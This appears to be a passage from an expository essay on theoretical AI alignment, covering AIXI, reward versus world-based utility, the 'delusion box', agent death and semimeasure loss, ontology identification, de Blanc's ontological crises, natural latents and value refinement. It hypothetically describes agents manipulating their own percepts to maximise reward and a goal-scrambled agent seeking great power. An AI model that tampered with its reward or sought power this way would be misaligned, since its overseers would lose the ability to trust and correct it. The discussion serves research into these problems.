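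That seems reasonable for a vault nobody can ever open. It is harder to accept for another of the essay's examples, a bodyguard robot that can save someone only by stepping in front of a bullet. The robot will receive no informative percepts afterwards, whether or not the person survives, so the two futures are the same instrumental state. Yet the robot's purpose is to keep the person alive, and everyone else can observe whether the person survives. The essay acknowledges that its formalism doesn't seem to support such sacrifices. One could give different rewards to "dead" states that look alike, but then the agent is not guaranteed, in general, to be able to learn to do well.

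de Blanc (2011), in *Ontological Crises in Artificial Agents' Value Systems*, remarks that AIXI avoids a related problem by caring only about percepts. A goal written in terms of a model of the world may lose its meaning when the agent replaces the model, whereas the set of possible percept sequences never changes. But de Blanc finds this unsatisfactory. People build agents to bring about changes in the world, and a reward signal is only a proxy for those changes, which the agent may try to manipulate.

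*Model-based Utility Functions* (Hibbard, 2011) describes a thought experiment by Ring and Orseau involving a "delusion box", a device that lets an agent choose its own percepts. Let p be the agent's probability that the box exists, and suppose its average reward without the box would be 0.5, on a scale from 0 to 1. Using the box is worth at least p, because it gives the maximum reward if it works. Not using it is worth at most 0.5p + (1 − p). So the agent should use the box once p exceeds 2/3, and it can raise p arbitrarily close to 1 by exploring. A utility function on full histories could penalise the moves that operate the box, since histories include moves, but the designer would have to know which moves those are.

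### When the percepts stop

The bodyguard may stop receiving percepts. The closest thing to this in a universal prior is its semimeasure loss, the amount by which the probabilities it assigns to the possible next percepts fall short of 1 in total.

Wyeth and Hutter's "perilous" environment shows how much depends on the value of this missing probability. At each step the agent chooses move 1 or move 2. Move 1 always gives a reward of 1. Move 2 gives a reward of 2 with probability ½, and otherwise the interaction ends before the agent gets the reward. The reward at step t is multiplied by 1/2^t.

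Always choosing move 1 is worth ½ + ¼ + ⅛ + … = 1. An agent that always chooses move 2 receives the reward at step t with probability 1/2^t, so its expected total is 2 × (¼ + 1/16 + 1/64 + …) = 2/3. The safe policy of always choosing move 1 is therefore better if termination counts as zero.

Now suppose that termination is worth k, whenever it happens. The risky policy is certain to terminate eventually, so it is worth 2/3 + k, which is more than the safe policy is worth if k exceeds 1/3. The agent knows the environment exactly, but the environment and the forecasts are the same for every k, so the forecasts can't determine which k is right.

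The timing of the termination reward also matters. Playing safe for n steps and then taking risks is worth 1 + k − 1/(3 × 2^n). For any positive k, delaying the switch by another step always increases this value, so no policy is best. A termination reward that never shrinks violates the continuity condition. If termination at step t is instead worth k/2^t, so that it shrinks like the other rewards, the risky policy is worth (2 + k)/3 and is better than always playing safe only when k exceeds 1.

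Martin, Everitt and Hutter (2016), in *Death and Suicide in Universal Artificial Intelligence*, interpret semimeasure loss as the agent's estimate of its chance of dying, where death means that it receives no more percepts and takes no more actions. They prove that, under AIXI's usual formula, death is equivalent to a permanent state with a reward of 0. The designer doesn't have to specify this value, because it follows from leaving the missing probability out of the sum.

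Subtracting the same amount from every reward normally doesn't change which policy is best, but it can when death is worth zero. Subtracting 3 from each reward in the perilous environment makes the safe policy worth −2 and the risky one −1/3. The risky policy is then better because dying ends the agent's losses. Martin and colleagues prove that an agent that knows its environment avoids certain death if rewards are never negative and it can still earn something, and seeks death if all rewards are negative.

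Semimeasure loss can also be read as ignorance. A program that stops producing output may just be a predictor that has run out of forecasts while the world continues. On this reading, Wyeth and Hutter treat the prior as a set of probability distributions, each sharing out the missing probability differently, and value a policy by the distribution that is worst for it. The lowest possible reward in the perilous environment is 1, so the worst continuation after the output stops is a reward of 1 at every step, which raises the value of the risky policy to 4/3. One could also rescale the forecasts so that they add up to 1, but the risky policy would then seem to give a reward of 2 every time.

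| Treatment of the missing probability | Always move 2 | Always move 1 | Better policy |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Death, worth 0 | 2/3 | 1 | move 1 |
| Death, worth k whenever it happens | 2/3 + k | 1 | move 2 if k > 1/3 |
| Ignorance, valued at its worst | 4/3 | 1 | move 2 |
| Rescaled away | 2 | 1 | move 2 |

Wyeth and Hutter know of no strong argument that semimeasure loss tends to match a real chance of death, and they concede that ignorance doesn't by itself justify pessimism. If rewards are never negative and 0 is a possible reward, interpreting the loss as death gives the same values as interpreting it as worst-case ignorance, which may be why the choice between them attracted little attention.

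Experience doesn't help much either. Suppose an agent gives even odds to the perilous environment and to a harmless one in which move 2 always pays 2. If it survives ten risky moves, the odds shift to 1,024 to 1 in favour of the harmless environment. This happens even if the perilous one is real, because the agent can't update on its own death. If it only ever plays safe, both environments predict the same percepts and the odds stay even. Martin and colleagues prove that AIXI's estimate of its chance of dying falls to zero along the path it follows, whatever the true risk.

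A utility function that covers finite histories could make the robot bodyguard behave well. It would give a high value to a history that ends with the robot blocking a bullet and a low value to one that ends with a pointless fall down the stairs, so k would depend on the history. For each way the robot could be destroyed, the designer would have to work out how likely the person is to survive.

### Valuing the program behind the percepts

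It would be simpler to say once that the person should survive and let the agent calculate the chances. Wei Dai proposed a way to do this in *Towards a New Decision Theory* (2009), the essay that introduced updateless decision theory. The agent has a list of programs P₁, P₂, P₃, … that its universe might be. Its utility function U is defined on their execution histories E₁, E₂, E₃, …, which record everything the programs do as they run, including steps that never affect the agent's percepts. The agent chooses the output that maximises the expected value of U(E₁, E₂, E₃, …). If its preferences about each program don't depend on what happens in the others, U reduces to a probability for each program and a utility for its execution.

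The diamond and the fake now belong to different executions, so U can assign them 10 and 0. At odds of 3 to 1, keeping the vault is again worth 7.5, but the agent calculates this number itself and would recalculate it under a different prior. The bodyguard's problem also disappears, because the program simulating the world keeps running after the bullet destroys the robot. A delusion box has less appeal to an agent that values something other than its percepts.

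It is hard to say what U should look for. The essay illustrates its theory with a short program about a bet, in which a variable called AI_balance holds the agent's money and the utility is that variable's final value. This works because the person who wrote the program chose the variable's name and knew what it stood for, but the program would run the same way if the variable were called x17.

No one has assigned meanings to the bits in a universal prior's programs. Suppose one program stores a 1 when the vault contains a diamond and a 0 when it contains a fake, and another does the reverse. Their other calculations match, and they produce the same percepts. A utility function that rewards a 1 in that position would favour diamonds in the first program and fakes in the second. Both programs have positive weight in the prior, as do countless others that spread the same information over thousands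 of bits. The utility function therefore needs a way to interpret each program.

Prediction does not require such an interpretation. The dominance property holds even for programs whose inner workings nobody understands, and a program that predicts badly loses posterior weight. But if U assigns the fake the diamond's value, the agent's forecasts are no worse, and nothing in its percepts corrects the error.

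Arbital's *Ontology identification problem* asks for a program that would turn as much of the universe as possible into diamond. It defines the amount of diamond as the number of carbon atoms covalently bound to four other carbon atoms, and allows the program unlimited computing power. Even so, Arbital describes this as a very difficult open problem. The definition helps only if a predictive program represents carbon atoms, and an arbitrary predictive program doesn't indicate which of its bits represent them, or whether any do. *Towards a New Decision Theory* similarly says that how to faithfully translate preferences about the physical world into preferences about programs is a major open problem.

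The 2011 essay *A way of specifying utility functions for UDT* (updateless decision theory) tries to get around this by avoiding the insides of programs. According to the essay, it seems hard to detect humans, or even paperclips, in the execution of an arbitrary physics program. It instead proposes choosing a string of bits that describes a paperclip and having the agent make this string more probable under the universal prior. An agent can influence that prior because the prior includes programs that simulate the agent's world. The essay predicts that the agent would remake the world to look like a paperclip from as many points of view as possible.

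So the agent would pursue the string rather than the paperclips. A commenter added that the physical state of a memory chip looks nothing like the string stored on it, and another replied that a short program can convert one into the other. The first commenter suggested a test: build a computer inside the Game of Life, a simple grid of cells that switch on and off, run it for a while, and then try to find the contents of its memory in the raw data. The contents are all in the data, but one has to know how the computer encodes them.

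Hibbard's model-based utility functions rely on the designer to know something about the world in advance. The agent first learns a model q₀ from its history h, choosing the program that maximises prior probability times the probability of the percepts. Its utility function u_q₀(h, z) may depend on the model's internal states z as well as on the history. Since the agent can't observe z, it averages:

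u(h) = Σ_z P(z | h, q₀) · u_q₀(h, z).

The utility function starts out as a description of something to find in the agent's model. In one of Hibbard's examples, a world consists of three on-off variables, s, r and v. The agent observes s and v, and its utility is 1 whenever its guess matches "the environment variable that is not observed". Once it has a good model, it finds that this description fits r and that r always repeats the previous value of s, so it can guess r correctly as long as it keeps observing s. The agent could overwrite its own observations but won't, because s departs from its usual pattern 1% of the time, and an agent that couldn't see these departures would gradually lose track of r. This reason disappears in a deterministic world, where, Hibbard notes, an agent with an accurate model gains nothing from further observation.

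Basing the utility on only the most probable model also has a drawback. Both vault programs fit the history equally well, so the agent picks the one with more prior weight. At odds of 3 to 1 for the diamond, it values the vault at 10 instead of 7.5, and at odds of 1 to 3 it would value it at 0 instead of 2.5. Hibbard's later book *Ethical Artificial Intelligence* (2014) makes explicit that a model-based utility is still a function of the entire history, because the agent infers its model from that history. Since the history is the same whether the vault holds the diamond or the fake, the agent can't value the two worlds differently, although it can represent the difference between them.

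The description may also fit nothing in the learned model, or several things. "The variable that is not observed" would refer to nothing if the agent observed all three variables, and would be ambiguous if two were unobserved. Hibbard therefore regards the description as a prior assumption about the environment and accepts that the method won't work in arbitrary environments. He expects it to work for agents in the physical world, where designers can describe a person by name, address and photographs. He assumes that algorithms exist for matching such descriptions to parts of a model.

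This is a serious limitation for an agent with a universal prior, because such a prior is meant to cover arbitrary computable environments. Hibbard replies that utilities defined on percepts have the same problem. Someone who knows nothing about an environment can't say which percepts would be good. Even a designer who relies on a reward signal assumes that the environment will reward the right things, which is substantial knowledge.

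The reply seems right, and it applies to the universal prior too. That prior makes almost no assumptions about the environment, so it can't supply the assumptions that a utility function depends on. Hibbard adds that most real agents should keep learning after they start pursuing their goals. As the model changes, the same description may match a different part of it, or none.

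## What happens to a goal when the agent's model of the world is replaced?

Hibbard's agent keeps one description of its goal and looks for a match in each new model. De Blanc studied a harder case, in which the utility function is defined on states of the old model that the new model doesn't contain. Suppose an agent knows only classical physics and wants to keep part of a room at a certain temperature. Its ontology, the set of states or objects it uses to model the world, consists of moving atoms, and its utility function calculates the temperature from their movements. The agent then adopts a quantum model, in which atoms are not fundamental or even clearly defined objects and may not appear at all. Its utility function now has no input, so the agent can't rank its plans.

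This is an ontological shift, where a new ontology replaces the agent's old one and may leave the original goal undefined. Defining the utility function on percepts would avoid this, but the agent would then have no goals about the room itself.

### Translating the utility function

de Blanc works with finite state models, in which the world is always in one of a finite number of hidden states. At each step the agent makes a move and the world enters a new state, with probabilities that depend on the move and the previous state. The agent then receives a percept, with probabilities that depend only on the new state. Both models use the same moves and percepts, because de Blanc treats these alphabets as fixed properties of the agent's body.

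Such a model consists of a matrix Tˣ for each move x and a matrix A. Each matrix has one column per state. A state's column in Tˣ lists the probabilities of the next state, and its column in A lists the probabilities of the percepts. Subscripts 0 and 1 mark the old and new models.

To carry the goal over, de Blanc looks for a map φ that assigns to each new state a probability distribution over old states. If φ(r|s) is the probability that new state s corresponds to old state r, the translated utility is

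U₁(s) = Σ_r φ(r|s) · U₀(r).

The agent values a new state at the average value of the old states that correspond to it. The map φ between the states should depend only on the structure of the two models, since the names of the states carry no information. If the models differ only in those names, φ should match each state with its counterpart, and if the models are nearly the same, φ should come close to this matching. Both models describe the same reality, so de Blanc expects them to be similar.

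The search for φ also involves a second map, φ⁻¹, from old states to new ones, which doesn't have to be an exact inverse. Together the maps should let each model simulate the other. To predict the effect of a move using the old model, the agent translates its current state with φ, applies T₀ˣ, and translates the result back with φ⁻¹. The prediction should be close to the one that T₁ˣ gives directly. The same should hold in the opposite direction, and both models should predict similar percepts.

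de Blanc measures closeness by the Kullback–Leibler divergence,

D(P‖Q) = Σ_i P(i) log(P(i)/Q(i)),

which is the extra log loss that a forecaster expects from using Q when the true distribution is P. For two matrices, he adds up the divergences of their columns. The maps φ and φ⁻¹ are those that minimise

Σ_x D(T₁ˣ ‖ φ⁻¹T₀ˣφ) + D(A₁ ‖ A₀φ) + Σ_x D(T₀ˣ ‖ φT₁ˣφ⁻¹) + D(A₀ ‖ A₁φ⁻¹).

(de Blanc's printed formula has an extra map in each of the terms with A, which makes the matrices the wrong size to multiply. The version above follows his description in words.)

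### A corridor with five squares

In de Blanc's example, an agent believes it is in a corridor of four squares. It can move left or right, and a move into the wall leaves it where it is. It can see whether it is at the left end, the right end or neither. Its utility is 1 at the right end and 0 elsewhere. Then it discovers that the corridor has five squares.

de Blanc used hill-climbing, which starts from random maps and keeps making small improvements until none helps. The search can get stuck at different solutions depending on where it starts. The best of ten runs produced this φ:

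| | New square 1 | New square 2 | New square 3 | New square 4 | New square 5 |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Old square 1 | 1 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Old square 2 | 0 | 1 | 0.503 | 0 | 0 |
| Old square 3 | 0 | 0 | 0.496 | 1 | 0 |
| Old square 4 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 1 |
| Translated utility | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 1 |

The new middle square corresponds about equally to the two old middle squares. Both had a utility of 0, so its translated utility is 0.503 × 0 + 0.496 × 0 = 0. The fifth square corresponds to the old right end, so its translated utility is 1 × 1 = 1. The agent therefore still heads for the right end, which seems to be what anyone would want.

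de Blanc mentions another answer that is just about plausible, which is to stand one step short of the right end because the corridor is longer than expected. In the old corridor, "the right end" and "three steps from the left end" were the same square, but in the new one they are different squares. The method chooses the right end because of what the agent sees. If new square 4 corresponded to the old right end, the old model would forecast a view of the right end with certainty, whereas the agent there sees neither end. The Kullback–Leibler divergence would then be infinite. But if the designer had wanted the agent to stand under a lamp three steps from the left wall, the method would send it to the wrong square, and nothing in either model would reveal the mistake.

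The maps are also less faithful than the result suggests. Moving right from new square 2 takes the agent to square 3, but the old model, with both translations, gives square 3 a probability of only 0.283 and square 4 a probability of 0.715. The two maps nearly undo each other, as de Blanc says, in a translation from four squares to five and back, which returns each middle square to itself with a probability of about 0.85. In a translation from five squares to four and back, the new middle square returns to itself with a probability of only 0.276, because the old model has no separate state for it.

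This could matter for a graded goal, though not for one that concerns only the right end. Suppose the four old squares had utilities of 0, 1, 2 and 3. The translated utilities are 0, 1, about 1.5, 2 and 3, so a step at either end of the corridor is worth twice as much as a step in the middle. A designer who wanted the agent as far to the right as possible might have preferred even steps of 0.75. With even steps, the agent would be indifferent between square 4 and a fair gamble between squares 3 and 5, since both are worth 2.25. With the translated utilities, square 4 is worth only 2, so the agent takes the gamble. To get even steps, the designer would have to supply a further preference about how goals should extend to new states.

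de Blanc presents the method as a way to open the subject. He calls it ad hoc, and notes that it applies only to a certain class of ontologies and would take too much computation for large ones. It doesn't cover an agent whose sensors or motors change, models with time steps of different lengths, or continuous models. He also questions the distinction between being unsure which model is right and being unsure which state the world is in. One could instead use a single large model, assign utilities to some of its states and have the agent generalise to the rest.

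In a 2011 discussion on the online forum LessWrong titled *Ontological Crises in Artificial Agents' Value Systems by Peter de Blanc*, one commenter agreed that the problem is important but thought the search for specific algorithms was doomed, or at least highly premature. The commenter wrote that choosing an ontology and moving to another involves too many hard philosophical problems. The lamp example supports this, because a better algorithm would not reveal what the designer meant by the old goal.

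Another commenter asked why de Blanc had chosen the Kullback–Leibler divergence, which is not symmetric, and wondered whether the asymmetry would make an agent behave erratically as it changed ontologies. For example, if P is a fair coin and Q is a coin that lands heads nine times out of ten, D(P‖Q) is about 0.74 bits and D(Q‖P) about 0.53. The criterion as a whole is symmetric, because swapping the two models and their maps only reorders its four terms. But a series of shifts can still distort a goal. If the agent returns to its original four-square model of the corridor and translates its graded goal back, the utilities come out as roughly 0, 1.1, 1.9 and 3. It could avoid this distortion by always translating from the original goal.

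### An agent that never gives up its ontology

In practice, de Blanc expects a designer to begin with many possible ontologies, write the goal for one of them and translate it into all the others before switching the agent on. The agent would then start with a complete utility function. A more general reply is that if an agent's prior and utility function share one sufficiently expressive ontology, no evidence can force the agent to abandon it. The agent explains whatever it sees in that ontology's terms, so its utility function still applies.

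The expressiveness of the ontology makes a large difference. Suppose the corridor agent can only consider models with four squares in which each move fails with probability 1/10. Under these models, three moves should usually be enough to walk from the left end to the right, but the agent needs four every time. The probability of needing exactly four is 3 × 0.1 × 0.9³, or about 0.22, so the probability of ten such walks in a row is about 1 in 4 million. Further walks like these can only confuse the agent more, because it can't consider any other kind of model.

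If the agent also considers models in which a square can take two moves to cross, it can explain every walk perfectly by supposing that one of the two middle squares is slow. This model has the same structure as a corridor with five squares and makes identical predictions. The agent still believes there are four squares, values the last one and walks to the right end. With the graded goal, the halfway point is worth 1 if the second square is slow and 2 if the third is slow. If the agent considers these two cases equally likely, it values the halfway point at 1.5, almost exactly what φ gave.

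Keeping the old ontology can have much stranger results. Arbital's *Ontology identification* describes AIXI-atomic, a variant of AIXI whose hypotheses are all simulated universes of classical atoms. Its goal is defined in terms of those atoms, and in the article the goal is to make diamonds. These universes can contain computers, and a large enough computer can simulate anything computable. When AIXI-atomic observes the results of quantum experiments, its simplest explanation is therefore that an enormous computer made of classical atoms is simulating quantum physics and controlling what it sees. The agent then tries to make diamonds in the universe outside the simulation. According to the article, it isn't obvious what behaviour this would lead to.

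Suppose an agent with de Blanc's temperature goal gives a probability of 0.999 to the giant-computer hypothesis and 0.001 to an ordinary room made of classical atoms, where some freak cause produced the quantum results. Turning on a heater would bring the ordinary room to the right temperature, which is worth 1, but would have no effect outside the simulation. The heater therefore has an expected value of 0.001. If nothing else is available, the agent turns it on, and its designers notice nothing unusual. But suppose performing some long calculation would warm the giant computer and raise the chance of the right temperature in the outer universe by 1 percentage point. That is worth about 0.01, so if the agent can't do both, it does the calculation and leaves the heater off.

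This reply supports part of the completeness argument. An ideal agent with a universal prior never needs to add a model, since discovering quantum physics only moves weight from some programs to others. If its utility function covers every program's execution, its goal is also never undefined. On this view, de Blanc's problem arises only for agents that replace one limited model with another. Real agents may have to do this, because they can't keep every model in mind.

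But a utility function can be defined everywhere and still miss what its designers cared about. Suppose the agent's utility is a constant c in every universe made of quarks, because the function finds none of its fundamental atoms there. If p is the probability of an atomic universe, whatever the agent does, and V(a) is the value of action a in such a universe, the expected utility is

p · V(a) + (1 − p) · c.

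The second term is the same for every action, so only atomic universes affect the choice, however small p is. *Ontology identification* points out that an agent that assigned zero probability to universes made of quarks would behave the same way. A complete prior therefore makes no difference to the agent's choices if its utility function ignores everything the prior adds.

The same article considers restricting how an agent may explain its percepts. For example, designers could require every explanation to be a network of causes, in which "the cause of this picture" refers to something definite. Such a language can still contain an explanation for every computable sequence of percepts, even though not every program counts as an explanation. Two priors can thus be equally complete about percepts even if designers can locate their goals in the models of only one. This approach could also fail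 if the simplest network turned out to simulate some other, unreadable program.

### How badly can a goal miss?

A larger error in the translated goal does not always mean more danger. LessWrong's *Ontological Crisis* notes that an agent that lost all ability to understand the world would pose no threat. Such a complete loss is also the least likely outcome, since an agent normally adopts a new model because it explains the evidence better.

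The goal could also become so scrambled that nothing the agent does affects it. This could happen if the utility depended on the exact positions of particles in a chaotic gas, with high and low values spread evenly over all the states that look alike. If influence is strictly impossible, the agent has no reason to prefer one plan to another and may be harmless. But as with the heater, an agent that gives a probability of 0.001 to being able to affect its goal will base all its decisions on that case, and it may want a great deal of power to improve its chances.

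A thoroughly scrambled goal is very dangerous if the agent can influence it, though the agent's behaviour may be odd enough for people to notice. A goal that still resembles the original but contains many errors is probably the most dangerous, because the agent would do what its designers expected in most ordinary situations. A goal with only a few errors is somewhat less dangerous, since some of the precautions its designers built in may have survived.

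*Ontology identification* points out a flaw in having an agent ask its designers when it is unsure how to reinterpret its goal. The agent needs some definition of who its designers are, and a definition in terms of carbon atoms would fail in the new model along with the rest of the goal.

### Concepts that carry over to new models

A designer could also try to write the goal in terms that any good model must contain. *Natural Latents* (Wentworth and Lorell, 2025) shows when this is possible. It concerns latent variables, quantities that a model doesn't observe directly but uses to explain what it does observe. Suppose an old and a new model make the same predictions about two observables, X₁ and X₂, which the old model explains with a latent variable Λ and the new one with Λ′. Suppose also that once the value of either latent variable is known, X₁ provides no further information about X₂,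 a condition the paper calls mediation.

They prove that Λ is guaranteed to be a function of Λ′, whatever the new model, exactly when Λ also satisfies a condition they call redundancy, meaning that one can work out Λ from X₁ alone and also from X₂ alone. If Λ is redundant, both observables contain the information about Λ, and anything the observables share must pass through Λ′, so Λ′ determines Λ. Conversely, the new model could use either X₁ or X₂ itself as its latent variable. The guarantee has to hold in both cases, so each observable must determine Λ on its own. A variable that satisfies both conditions is called a natural latent.

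The standard example is the temperature of a gas in equilibrium. Any sizeable portion of the gas is enough to determine the temperature, and the detailed states of two well-separated portions are roughly independent once the temperature is known. "The temperature together with the speed of one particular atom on the left" also satisfies mediation, but the gas on the right carries no information about that atom, so a new model might have no counterpart for its speed. The agent can keep its goal by replacing U(Λ) with U(f(Λ′)), where f recovers the temperature from the new latent variable Λ′.

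The theorem also holds approximately. In one example, someone flips a coin of unknown bias in two batches of 1,000 and notes which side is more common in each. The two batches nearly always agree unless the coin is close to fair. Given the result of the second batch, the average uncertainty about the first is about 0.058 bits, compared with 1 bit for a fair coin toss. The theorem implies that the coin's bias determines the more common side to within about 0.12 bits.

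For an ontological shift, the hardest condition to meet may be that the two models agree about the observables. In the gas example, a classical and a quantum model disagree about the observables, which are the detailed states of portions of gas. The agent would need something that both models describe in the same way, such as the readings of two thermometers. Even then, the theorem guarantees only that f exists. Wentworth and Lorell acknowledge that the agents still have to find out which words refer to which latent variables. Many goals also concern things that leave no trace in two separate places, and the theorem does not cover those goals.

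Engineers have had some success in finding such maps from data, at least between similar learned models. *Mapping representations in Reinforcement Learning via Semantic Alignment for Zero-Shot Stitching* (2025) describes a method called SAPS for agents that consist of an encoder, which turns images into an internal code, and a controller, which chooses moves from that code. SAPS estimates a simple transformation from one agent's code to another's, which lets the first agent's encoder work with the second agent's controller without retraining. In a car-racing game and a lunar-landing game, the combined agents did nearly as well as agents trained as a whole. The transformation has a similar role to φ, but it carries over a way of acting rather than a utility function. Because it is affine, it can only stretch, rotate, shear and shift the code, which may not be enough when two tasks have very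 different observations or rewards. Moving from atoms to quantum fields is presumably a much larger change than new scenery in a racing game.

### People who change their picture of the world

People go through ontological shifts too. In an example from LessWrong, a believer loses faith in God. Goals that came from a religious view of life may suddenly seem obsolete or even meaningless, and the person has to rebuild their preferences to suit the new view. *Ontology identification* describes a similar problem in someone who learns that everything consists of atoms and wonders how love or free will can fit in. It attributes the problem to human desires having evolved together with certain ways of representing the world, such as the way people imagine another person's feelings. A description of that same person as a mass of atoms doesn't trigger those desires, so the person seems to have disappeared.

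Most people who learn physics still care about their friends. They keep the everyday model for most purposes and use the physical one when they need it. *Ontology identification* predicts that a realistic artificial agent would similarly use models on several levels, representing wings when it reasons about aerodynamics and atoms when it reasons about chemistry. Such an agent might find a more efficient way to represent the things it cares about, and have to reattach its goal to the new representation, long before it discovered any new physics.

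Reattaching a goal can also mean deciding what it covers. An agent that values carbon and then learns about neutrons has to decide whether carbon-14, which forms the same chemical bonds as ordinary carbon but is heavier, counts as carbon. *Ontology identification* compares this to the question of how much people should care about chimpanzees. Someone who thinks of persons as indivisible can easily apply the word "person" to ordinary adults. Once they think of a mind as a collection of abilities, they find that chimpanzees have some, such as planning and empathy, but lack others, such as complex language. People who agree about which abilities chimpanzees have can still disagree about which of those abilities matter.

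## Can a distinction start to matter only once the agent has drawn it?

The question about chimpanzees comes up once people have changed their model of what a mind is. But someone can also come to value things more finely without changing her predictions. The job-seeker who had read the shift times in her contract makes the same forecasts after it strikes her that forty hours of night work are worse than forty hours of day work. She now assigns different utilities to the two, which she used to value equally.

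*Learning the Value of Value Learning* (London and Mohseni, 2025) models this kind of change, which it calls value refinement, and asks whether an agent should look for such distinctions before acting. In its example, an arborist and a baker find a rare orange in the wild and both claim it. They can divide it, or fight over the whole orange and risk getting nothing. Any division seems to give one of them more only by giving the other less, until they consider what "dividing the orange" could mean. The arborist wants the seeds, to grow more of the trees, and the baker wants the rind, for zest to use in pastries. If the arborist takes the seeds and the baker takes the rind, both do better than with half an orange each.

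The arborist and the baker both already knew that oranges have seeds and rind. The arborist may have learned that the baker wants the rind, but a universal prior covers facts of that kind. The rest of the discovery concerns how she describes her options and what she values in them.

### Splitting an act in two

London and Mohseni use a version of decision theory developed by the philosopher Richard Jeffrey and the mathematician Ethan Bolker. In this theory, acts, states and outcomes are all propositions, each with a probability and a utility. The propositions form an algebra, so one can combine them with "and", "or" and "not". One can also split any possible proposition into narrower ones, so one can always describe an act in more detail.

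The agent starts with a coarse algebra. It contains an act A, such as "divide the orange", but not the propositions B₁ and B₂, which specify how. When she draws the distinction, the acts A∧B₁ and A∧B₂ ("A and B₁", "A and B₂") replace A. Let u₁ and u₂ be the utilities she will give them, and let q be the probability of B₁ given A. She doesn't know these numbers beforehand, but she has a probability distribution μ over what they might turn out to be. London and Mohseni require the present value of A to equal its expected value after refinement:

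U₀(A) = E_μ[q·u₁ + (1 − q)·u₂].

They call this the refinement reflection principle. West's estimate of how much thinking remains relies on the same idea, that an agent can't predict which way further thought will move her.

Their theorem says that refining A before acting has strictly positive expected value under these conditions:

- A is at least as good as any other act she currently has.
- Her value for A satisfies the reflection principle.
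- She gives positive probability to u₁ and u₂ being different.
- B₁ and B₂ both have positive probability given A.
- Refining costs nothing.
- Once she has distinguished A∧B₁ from A∧B₂, she can choose between them.

The proof uses the fact that the larger of two numbers is at least their weighted average, and exceeds it if the numbers differ and both weights are positive. The expected value of the better half of A is therefore greater than the expected value of the average. By the reflection principle, the expected value of the average equals A's current value.

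Suppose A is worth 0, no other act is worth more, and q is 1/2. The agent expects one half of A to turn out to be worth +1 and the other −1, and thinks each half is equally likely to be the better one.

| How refinement might turn out | Probability | A∧B₁ | A∧B₂ | Average | Better half |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| B₁ is the good half | 1/2 | +1 | −1 | 0 | +1 |
| B₂ is the good half | 1/2 | −1 | +1 | 0 | +1 |

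The average is 0 in both rows, so she doesn't expect A as a whole to become better or worse. But she will be able to take the good half, whichever it is, so refining is worth 1 to her.

The gain disappears if some other act is worth 2, because she would choose that act anyway. It also disappears if she can't choose between the halves. If A is "draw a card from this shuffled deck", she can distinguish red cards from black ones and even prefer red, but drawing a card is still worth 0. If refining itself involves some loss, it is worthwhile only when that loss is below 1. For a series of refinements with ever smaller gains, London and Mohseni show that she should continue until the next expected gain is smaller than the loss.

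Refining an act can also help someone who can't say how to weigh one of her values against another. Suppose telling a friend the truth is honest but unkind, and staying silent is kind but dishonest. One way of telling the truth might be both more honest and kinder than silence, and then she doesn't need to weigh honesty against kindness. The model shows only that she may find such an act, provided she gives some probability to finding one.

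### Conflicts between two agents

London and Mohseni extend the model to zero-sum games, in which one player's gain is always the other's loss. If one player splits an act in two, both players may prefer the same half, and the other half then drops out of play. They argue that, because of this possibility, splitting the act raises the expected total payoff above zero in whichever equilibrium is best for the two players together. The proof assumes that the two halves are interchangeable beforehand, and that changes which help one player don't tend to hurt the other. The second assumption excludes chess and poker, where the rules keep the payoffs opposed. Since the result is about the total payoff, it doesn't guarantee that the player who splits the act ends up better off.

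They obtain a stronger result for bargaining, where both sides expect to gain from refinement if they might turn out to weight the parts of a good differently. If the arborist cares only about seeds and the baker only about rind, each gets all of what they wanted instead of half. The general result uses the Nash bargaining solution, which is the agreement that maximizes the product of the two players' gains.

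But the proof assumes that a player never loses under the Nash solution when more agreements become possible, which is false in general. Suppose two players can agree on payoffs of (0.75, 0.75), (1, 0), (0, 1) or any lottery between these, and get nothing if they disagree. The Nash solution is (0.75, 0.75), where the product of the payoffs is highest, at about 0.56. If (1, 0.7) becomes possible, the solution moves there because the product is 0.7, and the second player's payoff falls from 0.75 to 0.7. The result may well hold for the particular games that London and Mohseni describe, but it needs a different proof.

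### Predicting the effect of an unknown distinction

All of these results rely on μ, the agent's probability distribution over the results of drawing distinctions that haven't occurred to her. Odd as it seems, she can have such a distribution without knowing what B₁ and B₂ say, because μ covers only the numbers u₁, u₂ and q. Steele and Stefánsson defend a similar principle for credences, and point out that one can predict how greater awareness will affect one's attitudes without predicting what one will become aware of. For example, someone may go to a film festival hoping to discover a genre she can't yet name, and she can easily compare this with staying at home.

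They also argue for reflection principles of this kind. Suppose a woman prefers the beach to staying at home, but expects to prefer staying at home once she has thought of some further kind of weather. She should then be willing to pay now to remove the option of staying at home. She would be paying to act on less awareness instead of more, which does seem irrational if nothing else about her will change.

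Steele and Stefánsson (2022), in *Transformative experience, awareness growth and the limits of rational planning*, suggest basing the numbers in μ on past decisions of the same type. A person might have found that surprises after a change of career are sometimes moderately good and sometimes moderately bad. If surprises have mostly been bad, then by the reflection principle she should lower her value for the act now.

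This seems good enough when refining loses her nothing, because she only has to think that the two halves might differ. When refining involves a loss, she also needs to know how much they differ. If she expects the halves to be worth +0.01 and −0.01 instead of +1 and −1, refining gains her only 0.01, which doesn't make up for a loss of 0.1. In a situation unlike any she has faced, her estimate of the difference could be close to arbitrary. Steele and Stefánsson concede that their principle, which requires an agent to have her possible future evaluations in mind, may rarely apply.

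An observer would also have trouble measuring such an estimate. The patient who bet on the new medicine but refused to take it revealed her fear of consequences she couldn't describe. But if an agent suspects that every contingency she can describe divides further by some property she can't name, the observer has no fully described case to use for comparison.

An agent who suspects nothing either has no μ or is certain that u₁ equals u₂. This is probably true of the stone collector who has never distinguished gold from pyrite when considering what he values. The theorem gives him no reason to think again, although he might gain more from doing so than anyone else.

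### The agent with nothing left to refine

London and Mohseni compare these agents with an unbounded agent, who has already evaluated every possible refinement. Her algebra contains all conceivable propositions, she distinguishes her acts as finely as her control over them allows, and her probabilities and utilities are fully specified. She therefore has nothing left to refine in her beliefs, her acts or her utilities.

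A universal prior completes only the agent's beliefs about percepts, or about percepts and moves if it is a joint prior. A joint prior could supply q for any two ways of carrying out A that differ in the agent's moves, but it doesn't supply u₁ or u₂. In the small case above, the reflection principle requires u₁ and u₂ to average 0 over all the ways refinement might go. The values +1 and −1 satisfy this, and so do −1 and +1, 0 and 0, or 50 and −50. An agent could therefore forecast perfectly and still know nothing about which half of A to choose.

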